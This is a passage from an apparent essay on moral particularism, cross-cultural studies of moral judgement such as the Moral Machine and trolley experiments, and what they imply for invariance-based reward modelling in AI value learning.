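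Kagan's diagnosis is that the ubiquity thesis rests on a further assumption, that each factor makes its own separate contribution to an act's moral status and that the contributions add up. Let $h$ be how bad it is to let someone die, $k$ be 1 if the agent kills and 0 if he lets die, and $a$ be the extra badness of killing. If the contributions add up, the total is

$$B = h + a\,k,$$

and killing is worse by $a$ in every pair. Factors can combine in other ways, however. Kagan discusses self-defence, where it seems permissible to kill an attacker and also permissible to let him die. Let $s$ be 1 if the victim is the attacker and 0 otherwise, and suppose that

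$$B = (1 - s)(h + a\,k).$$

With $h = 2$ and $a = 3$, killing a bystander has a badness of 5 and letting one die has a badness of 2. For an attacker, both are 0. Someone who looked only at attackers would conclude that killing is no worse than letting die, although in this formula it is worse by 3 whenever the victim is innocent. If an excuse halved the badness instead of cancelling it, killing an attacker would still be worse than letting one die, but by 1.5 instead of 3. So even if the difference never vanished, its size in one pair of cases would not carry over to another. Kagan rejects the idea that killing is worse in itself than letting die, so he was criticising an argument for a conclusion he accepts.

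A defender of additivity can reply that killing is worse than letting die in the bathtub case too, but that Smith and Jones are both so wicked that people don't notice the difference. This is plausible if people rate each man separately, since both ratings will be near the end of the scale. Asking people which man is worse would test this. If the contributions add up, the gap in badness is the same in both pairs, so people should choose Smith over Jones about as often as they choose the man who runs the swimmer down over the man who leaves her.

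Frances Kamm, who thinks that killing and letting die do differ morally, defends the principle of contextual interaction, which holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts. If she is right, a well-matched pair in which a factor matters still shows that it can matter, but a pair in which it makes no difference shows nothing about other cases. A developer who finds that people ignore length in a hundred pairs of factual answers has therefore not shown that length never matters to them. Linear IRM relies on a bolder inference, since it gives a feature no weight anywhere if the feature's weight differs between environments, as it did with bluntness in the feedback example.

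### Reasons that switch off or change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the holism of reasons, which holds that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the other side. He applies this to reasons of every kind. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The fact that the law forbids an act is usually a reason against doing it, but if the law intrudes on private matters it should not govern, that fact can be a reason to do the act in protest.

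*Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Nate Jackson, 2016) includes two of Dancy's moral examples. In the first, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if it turns out the lender stole it. In the second, a father hurts his daughter while taking a pin out of her heel, and Dancy says her pain does not count against what he does.

Holism depends on separating reasons from the conditions that affect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an enabler, which lets the humour count as a reason for making the remark. An unduly sombre mood is an intensifier, because it makes the humour count for more, and an attenuator would make it count for less. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may be a defeater, so that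 the humour stops being a reason at all. In symbols,

$$V = e\,m\,w f + r,$$

where $f$ is how funny the remark is, $w$ is the usual weight of humour, and $r$ is the total of all the other reasons. The switch $e$ is 1 if the humour counts and 0 if an enabler is missing or a defeater is present. It is −1 if the context turns the reason round, as the drug does. The multiplier $m$ is above 1 for an intensifier and below 1 for an attenuator.

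Suppose a remark's humour is worth 3 and its offensiveness −5. If the offence outweighs the humour, the total is −2. If the offence defeats the humour, so that the humour counts for nothing, the total is −5. Either way, one should not make the remark. The two cases can be distinguished by comparing two equally offensive remarks, only one of which is funny. If the humour still counts, the funny remark scores 3 points higher, and under the Bradley–Terry model about 95 per cent of people will prefer it. If the offence has defeated the humour, the two remarks score the same.

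This comparison supports Dancy on the book but not on the pin. If a stolen book could go either to the person who lent it or to a stranger, the lender seems to have no better claim. But Jackson reports that a painless way of removing the pin would have been preferable. That suggests that the pain counts against the act, and that the father was right because he had a stronger reason for it. Some apparent examples of holism are therefore ordinary cases of outweighing, in which every weight stays fixed and an invariance constraint on weights would do no harm.

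### Writing the context into the reason

One reply to Dancy is that he has described the reasons incompletely. Perhaps the whole reason for keeping an ordinary promise is "I promised, freely, to do something that is not itself immoral", rather than just "I promised". That fuller reason always counts in favor of keeping the promise, because it is absent from Dancy's counterexamples, such as a promise made under duress.

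Dancy gives two answers. The first is that the description has no obvious stopping point, since someone can always think of another circumstance that would cancel the promise. The second is that the longer description mixes up two roles. My promise counts in favour of doing what I said I would do, while the absence of duress only allows the promise to count. He concludes that the finished description guarantees that it contains a reason, and he sees no need for such a guarantee. A. W. Price has objected that reasons this large would seldom occur twice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate.

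The distinction may matter a great deal for understanding what people are doing when they deliberate, but verdicts can't reveal it. Let $p$ be 1 if I promised and $q$ be 1 if nobody forced me. Dancy and his opponents both accept a contribution of

$$w\,p\,q,$$

and this product stays the same if $p$ and $q$ swap places. Nothing in it marks one as the reason and the other as the enabler. A reward model trained on people's choices would learn the same scores whichever side is right.

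The reply also succeeds too easily, because any rule that turns a list of yes-or-no features into a score can be written as a fixed-weight sum of single features and combinations of them. Ten features give 1,023 possible terms, and twenty give over a million. Whole reasons can therefore always be given fixed weights, however much the weights of the simple features vary. Similarly, describing outcomes finely enough could defend any set of preferences against Broome's charge of inconsistency.

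Wolfgang Schwarz accepts something like this consequence. He treats additivity as a constraint on how we describe our values systematically, rather than a substantive claim about them. For example, we might think happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, which looks like an interaction between happiness and virtue. Schwarz removes it by saying that what matters is whether people get what they deserve. This description is better because the single idea of desert replaces two separate facts about happiness. A long list of unrelated combinations would satisfy the constraint equally well, but it wouldn't explain anything.

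If this first reply is right, an invariance method can still find something stable, but it is a rule, and calling it a "weight" is misleading. "A free promise to do something permissible" may have the same weight everywhere, but only because the description of the feature already includes the rule relating promises to their circumstances. Someone has to supply those circumstances before a model can learn the rule.

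### Learning right and wrong from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that there must be such a rule, because otherwise nobody could have learned to use moral words. They begin with how new facts change our moral judgments. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge that she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change our verdict. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict.

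These reversals are not evidence for holism. Suppose that breaking a promise counts −1, each life saved +10 and each life lost −10. The total is −1 if nothing else is at stake, 9 if breaking the promise saves one life, and −21 if three people also die. The verdict changes twice even though the weights stay the same.

Their argument concerns how we get from such cases to new ones. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some way we can describe without moral words. Each of us learned "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and we now apply them to new acts, usually well enough for other people to understand us. This is possible only if the acts we call right share some pattern that a learner could pick up, because otherwise no number of examples would help us judge the next one.

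Dancy considers learning from experience the hardest of the problems that critics raise about rationality. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he answers that people do learn moral concepts from instances, but that the similarities they rely on can be ones that a particularist accepts too. In the encyclopedia entry he compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without deriving them from one core meaning. Similarly, someone with experience of cruelty knows a range of differences that cruelty can make, and can recognise a new one. She learns from past cases what to look out for, but they don't settle her judgement of a new case. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, notes that Dancy allows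 principles a modest role, as reminders of the importance that a property can have.

Dancy has also suggested that artificial neural networks might help to explain this kind of learning. This supports his opponents as much as him, because a trained network has fixed parameters and uses one function to reach a verdict on every case, even if nobody could write that function down as a list of moral principles. Dancy could still deny that the function is a principle, since principles are supposed to explain why acts are right. But reward modelling requires only that people's judgements follow some function, whether or not that function explains why acts are right.

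The learnability argument supports a stable rule but not stable weights, because a language learner can pick up a pattern in which features interact. Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, separate particularism about principles from particularism about reasons. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reject particularism about principles while accepting that a feature counts for an act in one case and against it in another.

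The argument shows at most that there is a pattern in the kinds of cases that people learn from and broadly agree about. It doesn't show that the same pattern holds in every community, or in cases unlike any that people have yet judged. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, denies that arguments of this kind refute even the thesis that moral concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to have no pattern in non-moral terms. If Dancy's comparison with "and" is right, what stays the same may be the way people extend a concept from old cases to new ones, rather than the rule for applying it.

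### Principles that allow for exceptions

A third group of philosophers accepts Dancy's examples but still defends principles, arguing that even if every reason varies with context, the variation may follow a rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Kant, who believed firmly in principles, can be read as a holist about happiness. On this reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

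McKeever and Ridge propose default principles. One such principle might be that having promised to do something is a reason to do it, provided that no other feature of the situation explains why it isn't. Pekka Väyrynen proposes hedged principles, which describe the exceptions more fully. Roughly, a hedged principle refers to whatever makes a feature matter when it does, and the exceptions are cases where this basis is missing. If lying is wrong because it betrays trust, a bluff in a card game is an exception, since the players aren't trusting one another. The hedge therefore gives some guidance about cases that nobody has listed in advance.

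Default principles alone don't guarantee that the exceptions are manageable, so McKeever and Ridge appeal to practical wisdom. A wise person judges reliably across the full range of new situations. McKeever and Ridge think she could do this only if finitely many features can be reasons, and finitely many enablers and defeaters affect those features in regular ways. Her ability would then presuppose a complete set of principles, whether or not she could state them.

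Dancy answers that different verdicts on similar cases do need an explanation, but that pointing to the difference between the cases is enough. That difference need not have the same effect elsewhere. He says that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles that exist are "cosmic accidents". Other critics doubt that anyone is as wise as the argument requires. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) rejects the argument from practical wisdom and offers an explanation, which a particularist could accept, of how someone can know that a particular act is right. A more modest wisdom, which works in familiar circumstances but may fail in very strange ones, doesn't require a complete set of principles.

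Selim Berker described a problem for particularism, too, in 2007. Particularists typically explain a reason as something that counts in favour of an act. Berker argues that they are also committed to denying that any finite formula determines the verdict from the reasons in a case. But without such a formula, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means. In the joke example, it made sense to say that humour contributed 3 points because there was a total to contribute to.

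Hedged principles are the most favourable outcome for invariance methods, because they give a stable rule in which each feature has a usual weight that only a limited set of conditions can change. To use this rule, a developer has to record those conditions. If duress is more common in one country's data than in another's and nobody records it, promises will have a different average weight in each country, and exact linear IRM will discard them, just as it discarded bluntness when nobody recorded who was asking. If duress is recorded in both countries, the constraint can keep the full weight of a promise made freely.

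### A core that does not vary

Some philosophers argue that a limited set of features has stable weight across cases. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that certain basic considerations, such as justice and keeping promises, always count, although others may outweigh them. Roger Crisp argues that the virtues are fixed in this way, so the honesty or generosity of an act is always a reason to do it, while less basic reasons vary from case to case. Garrett Cullity also argues that some considerations vary and others do not.

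Dancy objects that even virtues can fail to count in an act's favour. It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is no reason to wipe it. Rebecca Stangl agrees with him about virtues but thinks vices always count against an act. She argues that being merciful can lead someone to miss the aim of another virtue, such as justice, whereas a vice is itself a tendency to miss a virtue's aim. Dancy disagrees, since he thinks a cruel response may sometimes be what the circumstances call for.

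If Crisp or Stangl is right, an invariance constraint can identify weights that hold in every case, but only if the model receives features such as cruelty or dishonesty. These features are moral descriptions, and whether they apply depends on context. The same blunt sentence may be cruel to a mourner but useful to a professional. Cruelty could then have the same weight in both conversations even if bluntness did not, and the model would have to learn from the context which sentences were cruel.

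## Comparing moral judgements across cultures

If cruelty always counts against an act, it should do so in every society. A designer can test such claims by treating each society as an environment and checking which links between a case and a judgement hold in all of them. Several large studies allow this check, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing why people's answers differ.

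### Circumstances, weights and meanings

People in two societies may share the same values but judge an act differently because their circumstances differ. Suppose everyone in two towns thinks that neighbours should help those who can't look after themselves. In one town old people live on state pensions, and in the other they depend on the family next door. Refusing to bring an old man food will seem much worse in the second town. Different beliefs about the facts can also lead people with the same values to different judgements. People who think a spring is poisoned will condemn anyone who gives its water to a child.

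Alternatively, people may agree about the facts but weigh considerations differently. Two societies may both think that age and the number of people saved matter when not everyone can be rescued, but one may give age more weight.

The same question may mean different things in different places. A question about obedience may make people think of children in one country and soldiers in another, much as annotators can read "helpful" differently.

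*Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division, arguing that values vary in how people interpret them, in what it takes to live up to them, and in how people rank them. To protect the worst-off, for example, the designer of a lending system should worry most about approving loans that people can't repay, while the designer of a medical system should worry most about missed diagnoses. The paper's example of varying interpretation is whether "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" counts as hate speech. People who understand the sentence in the same way may still have a moral disagreement about what hate speech is, so this is more than a problem of translation.

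The boundary between circumstances and weights can also be unclear. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* (2024) draws partly on answers from 6,665 people at 41 universities in 35 countries. If people moralise more in unequal societies, they may be responding to worse behaviour around them, or inequality may have changed how much they care about the same behaviour.

Ideally, an invariance constraint would keep a value whose effects vary only with circumstances, and wouldn't discard one because a question was ambiguous. How it should handle real differences in the weight cultures give a value is a moral question.

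### Testing whether a question measures the same thing

Psychologists have a standard way to look for differences in meaning. They usually measure a value with several statements, and assume that person $i$ in group $g$ answers statement $j$ according to

$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\eta_i$ is how strongly the person holds the value, $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the answer changes with it, $\tau_{jg}$ is a baseline level of agreement, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. This property has three levels:

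| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements go with which value | Whether the value has the same general structure |
| Metric | Also $\lambda$ for each statement | How strongly the value is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also $\tau$ for each statement | Group averages |

Researchers test for these levels by fitting the model several times, each time forcing more of its parameters to be equal across groups, and checking whether it fits the answers noticeably worse.

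Suppose two groups value family loyalty equally, with an average $\eta$ of 4. Three statements measure it, each with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0$. One of them is "You should not report a relative to the police". People in group A take this to mean that the relative might face a fair trial. People in group B take it to mean that the police will beat him, so they agree 1.5 points more, however loyal they are. Group A averages 4 on all three statements, while group B averages 4, 4 and 5.5, or 4.5 overall. Group B looks half a point more loyal, but the scalar test would show that the groups answer the police statement differently even when they are equally loyal. Without that statement, both groups average 4.

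A questionnaire can pass the scalar test and still give a misleading comparison, because the test can miss a bias that affects every statement. If people in group B agreed 1.5 points more with all three statements, perhaps because they think it polite to agree, their answers would look the same as if they valued loyalty 1.5 points more. In general, raising every $\tau_j$ by $c\lambda_j$ has the same effect on the averages as raising the group's average $\eta$ by $c$.

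Differences in how people use a scale can be disastrous for an invariance constraint. Suppose two groups judge AI responses by the same list of weights $w$, but group B spreads its ratings 1.5 times as widely. With independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, as in the feedback example, exact linear IRM requires the model's weights $v$ to satisfy

$$v^\top(v - w) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^\top(v - 1.5\,w) = 0.$$

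Subtracting one from the other gives $v^\top w = 0$, and then $v^\top v = 0$, so every weight must be zero. The model would then learn nothing, even though the two groups rank all responses in the same order. Comparisons have a similar problem, because under the Bradley–Terry model a group that chooses more erratically looks like one that cares less about everything. The softer penalty that developers use in practice would do less damage. A developer could also standardise each group's ratings before training, but this would hide any real difference in how strongly the groups feel.

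The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the best-known questionnaire on moral values, has not done well in these tests. It measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 2019 Burak Doğruyol and colleagues analysed answers to a short version from 30 societies. The statements formed the same five groups in Western and non-Western samples, but how strongly they reflected the underlying values differed between the samples, so the questionnaire had configural but not metric invariance. A 2020 analysis of 27 countries by Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier did not support even the five-part structure. These results make it unsafe to use average scores to conclude that one country cares more about loyalty than another. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire that divides fairness into equality and proportionality. The original did not distinguish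 people who want equal shares from people who want rewards to match contributions.

A scale can also rank societies by a standard that only some of them accept. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg scored people on a scale of moral development with abstract principles near the top. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) reports that people in collectivist cultures appeal to convention more often and so score lower. Kohlberg thought their way of life held back their moral development, but according to the review, his supposedly universal morality is typically Western, and other moralities can be equally sophisticated while resting on different principles.

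### Forty million decisions about crashing cars

The largest study of moral differences between countries, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), collected choices instead of questionnaire answers. Its website showed people a self-driving car about to crash and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. The accidents varied in nine respects, including the number of people at risk, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

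The researchers measured each preference by how much a characteristic changed the chance that people would spare someone, averaged over everything else in the accidents. For example, being young instead of old raised the chance of being spared by 49 percentage points. Because these are averages, they don't show whether age matters less when many lives are at stake. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, splitting the sample by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference. Both men and women preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

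The 130 countries with at least 100 participants fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one contains Latin America along with France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also cared less about sparing humans over pets. According to Awad and colleagues, a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate preference for people crossing legally were the only two that seemed equally strong in all three clusters.

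A rule that kept only weights shared by all three clusters would therefore discard the three strongest preferences in the study. A car that followed the remaining preferences would give some weight to jaywalking but none to how many people it killed. With only three environments, linear IRM might keep more, because some combination of the other seven factors could pass its test. A rule that kept every preference with the same direction in all three clusters could keep much more, but it would provide no basis for deciding how much weight to give each one.

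Even the preference for people crossing legally varies at a finer scale, and was weaker in countries that were poorer or had weaker legal institutions. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there more often see others break rules without punishment. This could be a difference in circumstances, since crossing on red is weak evidence of recklessness in a city where everybody does it. A designer would keep the preference if they used clusters as environments, but discard it if they used countries.

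Language does not seem to explain the clusters, because the same three appeared among participants who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions. But the participants were volunteers who had come across a website, so they don't represent their countries.

Published summaries of the data can also mislead. The project's website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores for four countries. For sparing more people, they are 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's score means only that its preference is the weakest of the 117 ranked countries. Anyone who used the scores as weights would wrongly conclude that people in Japan have no preference for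 sparing more people.

Countries may also be the wrong units to compare. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred written descriptions of people's values from their judgements, then grouped people by those descriptions. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups. If every country has a similar mix of people who weigh things differently, the country averages will agree, and a constraint applied across countries will not detect the disagreement within each country.

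### The order of the trolley cases

People in different countries might rank cases in the same order even if they disagree about each case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, tested this with three versions of the trolley problem. In all of them, a runaway railway wagon will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one. In Switch, he can divert the wagon onto a side track, where it will hit one person. Loop is the same except that the side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the wagon. In Footbridge, he has to push a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path.

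Awad and colleagues analysed 70,000 responses in ten languages from people who had judged all three cases, in countries with at least 200 such people. On average across countries, 81 per cent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The researchers think basic cognitive processes explain this better than cultural norms do, and some psychologists have proposed a universal moral grammar.

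The size of the differences was less uniform. As samples grew, the gap between Switch and Loop became similar across countries, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge did not. Overall willingness to sacrifice someone also varied widely. In Footbridge, an average of 51 per cent supported the sacrifice, with majorities in favour in some countries and against in others.

People in two countries can rank the three trolley cases identically but disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable. Each case is a choice between acting and doing nothing, so this disagreement doesn't cancel out when the two options are compared. In Footbridge, acting scores higher than doing nothing in one country and lower in another. A constraint could preserve the ranking of the three sacrifices, but an assistant couldn't determine from the ranking alone whether to recommend any of them.

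Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to endorse sacrifice in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easier to form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Earlier studies in Western societies had found that people trust someone less if they endorse such a sacrifice. A person who can't easily replace friends has more to lose by appearing untrustworthy, and may keep quiet about an unpopular view or come to find it unthinkable. The data don't show whether the countries differ in what people value or only in what they say.

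The sample was also unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave details about themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) presented trolley problems to horticulturalists in Nicaragua, a population that such websites rarely reach, and found that they readily accepted sacrificing one person to save more people.

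### What makes a sacrifice worse

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man uses physical force on the victim and needs the victim's death to save the five. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, separated these two factors. They repeated an American study with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into the same three clusters as in the Moral Machine. Each participant rated, from 1 to 9, how acceptable the sacrifice was in one trolley case and in a similar case about a speedboat.

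| Cluster | Points lost through force, trolley | Points lost through force, speedboat | Extra points lost through force when the death is a means, trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 | −0.11 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.23 |

Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in every cluster and in both kinds of case, but in the speedboat case the effect was over twice as large in the Eastern cluster as in the Western one. Requiring exactly equal effects across clusters would therefore be too strict a test here too.

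The last column shows an interaction, in which force affects judgements more when the victim's death is a means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. The evidence for this was very strong in the Western cluster. It was inconclusive in the other two, although the Southern estimate was nearly as large as the Western one. The researchers wanted 1,800 people per cluster for this test. After excluding people who were confused, failed attention checks or already knew the trolley problem, among others, they had 2,971 in the Western cluster, 690 in the Southern and only 323 in the Eastern. When they included the excluded people, they also found strong evidence for the interaction in the Eastern cluster, but only in the trolley case.

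It is unclear whether the interaction differs between cultures or whether Bago and colleagues had too few participants to detect it. The same uncertainty affects any constraint based on small samples. With 323 people, a designer may miss a real difference in a weight or mistake a chance difference for a cultural one. Preference datasets often have far fewer annotators from most countries.

### Accidents, intentions and excuses

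The 42-country and 45-country studies reached mainly well-educated people with internet access. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a Ukrainian village. Participants heard stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. Versions of the stories differed in whether the person acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether they had a motive for the act or a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and what others would think.

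Overall, the odds of a rating one point harsher were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. This ratio was about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, a Fijian island. In judgements of poisoning a well, for example, intention mattered a great deal in the two Western societies and little or not at all in some others.

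In a separate set of stories, the attacker had an excuse for hitting someone. Virtually everywhere, people judged the act much less harshly if it was in self-defence or if the attacker needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society excused an attacker who sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for acting play some part in moral judgement in every society, but that the part they play varies. An invariance constraint across these ten societies would probably remove intention. It might keep self-defence if it tolerated some variation, since most societies judged hitting someone in self-defence to be roughly neutral, while the two Western ones praised it.

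The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings are comparable. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, he questions whether "bad", "on purpose" and "punish" mean nearly the same thing across these societies. He suggests that people on Yasawa may have thought it proper to answer every question by pointing to the middle of the scale. The theft story is also about strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Clark Barrett replies that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation, but that his team chose to collect comparable data from many places even though this meant understanding each place less well. Another commentator, Thom Scott-Phillips, asks how the team can then be confident that moral judgements themselves vary.

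In the excuse stories, Yasawans gave different ratings when the attacker acted in self-defence or to put out a fire, so they could evidently use the scale to express a difference. This is some evidence against Sperber's suggestion about the scale. Yasawans may still have avoided expressing views about intentions, since Barrett and colleagues note reports of norms in that region against speculating about other people's reasons.

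Fieldwork in Madagascar shows that people's answers can hide a shared concern with intention. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that people there expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community must help to repair the damage. People in Madagascar understand that intention matters for other wrongs, and even for incest, although these responses alone would suggest otherwise. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are considering two issues at once, one about blame and a more troubling one about what incest would do to society. A learner that recorded a single verdict would fail to separate the two.

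Western societies also sometimes ignore intention. American law punishes speeding whether or not the driver meant to speed, and *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) points out that in some contexts, people everywhere judge others only by actions and outcomes. Some of the variation between societies may therefore come from differences in when they ignore intention.

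### Cooperation in sixty societies

Broader moral themes vary less across cultures. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, sharing disputed resources fairly, and respecting others' property. They found 962 cases where people judged one of these behaviours good or bad, and in 961 people judged it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others.

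Critics object that the categories are broad enough to cover very different moralities. Two societies that approve of helping one's group may disagree about who belongs to it, and about whether helping it justifies raiding the neighbours. The survey recorded whether people called a behaviour good, but not how much it mattered when it conflicted with something else. Curry himself thinks that societies rank the seven behaviours differently. Not all seven appeared in the records of every society. The search also could not show that morality consists only of cooperation, because the researchers looked only for cooperative behaviours.

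For value learning, the survey is good evidence of whether some considerations count for or against an action. It is of little use when considerations conflict, such as when returning a favour means neglecting one's family, and those are the cases where a reward model is needed.

### A shared core or a lowest common denominator

One reading of these results is that human morality has a shared core. People in 42 countries judge pushing someone off a bridge to be worse than diverting a wagon, people from Los Angeles to Yasawa treat self-defence as an excuse for violence, and people almost everywhere approve of helping their families. Researchers found these regularities with quite different methods, so it is unlikely that all the regularities are artefacts. A developer whose assistant will have users in every country has good reason to start from considerations that all those users recognise.

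On the other reading, the judgements that cultures share are a lowest common denominator that describes nobody's morality. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1994 that people start with a full local morality, rather than adding local detail to a thin universal one. In his view, they discover the thin morality on particular occasions, when they find what they have in common with outsiders.

The difference matters if a model makes decisions using only the features that have the same weight everywhere. Suppose people in three societies like doctors to save time, which counts +1. In the first society, leaving the patient out of a decision counts −2 and leaving out the family counts 0. In the second, leaving out the patient counts 0 and leaving out the family counts −2. In the third, leaving out the patient counts −3 and leaving out the family counts 0. Only saving time has the same weight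 in all three, so exact linear IRM keeps only that feature if the features are independent. If a doctor saves time by consulting nobody, the societies score this at −1, −1 and −2, but the model scores it at +1 because it ignores objections that differ between societies.

An invariance constraint can also retain a consideration that should be rejected. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises the Moral Machine for leaving out racial and ethnic bias, which is widespread, and for not evaluating the preferences it did record. A preference for one's own ethnic group, like flattery, would survive the constraint if it were equally strong everywhere. Moral Machine participants' strong preference for sparing the young already conflicts with official German guidelines for self-driving cars, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age.

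The first reading is more convincing as a description of what people have in common, and the second as a warning about using it to score actions. Part of what people share may be a way of responding to context. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) compared five small-scale societies with two large ones. It found that people generally condemned a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved it. A model could not learn this pattern from data that left out when and where acts took place and what the authorities thought of them, however many societies the data covered.

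## Looking for a stable process behind changing judgements

Two people can form their judgements in the same way and still disagree about a case, and even about how much each consideration counts. A researcher looking for such a shared process has to specify its inputs, because a model can learn only from what its designer records. For value learning, the process must also separate what people value from the mistakes they make in acting on it.

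### A grammar of right and wrong

The legal scholar John Mikhail's theory of universal moral grammar is one of the most detailed proposals. It develops a comparison that the philosopher John Rawls drew between moral judgement and language. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Noam Chomsky explained this by proposing that speakers use an unconscious system of rules, which is partly innate. Mikhail thinks people judge actions with a similar system.

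On his account, people first turn a story into a structured description of the act. They put the events in causal order, mark each effect as good or bad, and work out which effects the agent intended and which were only side effects. They then apply a few rules that resemble legal ones. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly deliberate harmful contact without consent. Another, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a bad side effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the good outweighs the bad, and there is no better option.

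These rules explain why people treat the trolley cases differently. In Switch, diverting the wagon is enough to save the five, and the man on the side track dies as a side effect. In Footbridge, the collision with the man's body stops the wagon, so pushing him is intentional battery.

Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others tested the idea online in a study published in 2007. About 85 per cent of people permitted the sacrifice in a case like Switch and 12 per cent in a case like Footbridge. A closer comparison used two cases in which the side track loops back towards the five. If a heavy man on the loop stopped the train, 56 per cent permitted diverting it. If a heavy object stopped the train and a man happened to be standing in front of it, 72 per cent did. Most people couldn't give a reason that explained their pattern of answers, as one would expect if the rules are unconscious. Mikhail adds that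 children of three or four already use intention to distinguish acts with the same result, and argues that they are taught too little to have learned this from instruction.

The percentages don't fit the theory well, though. Applied strictly, the rules forbid using the man on the loop just as much as pushing the man off the bridge, since both plans need a body to stop the wagon. Yet more than half of the participants allowed the first, and people in the 42-country study also endorsed Loop much more often than Footbridge. Using someone as a means seems to make an act less acceptable, but not to decide by itself whether people allow it. Joshua Greene and colleagues also found in 2009 that far more people would drop the man through a trapdoor by pulling a switch than push him, although both plans use his body in the same way.

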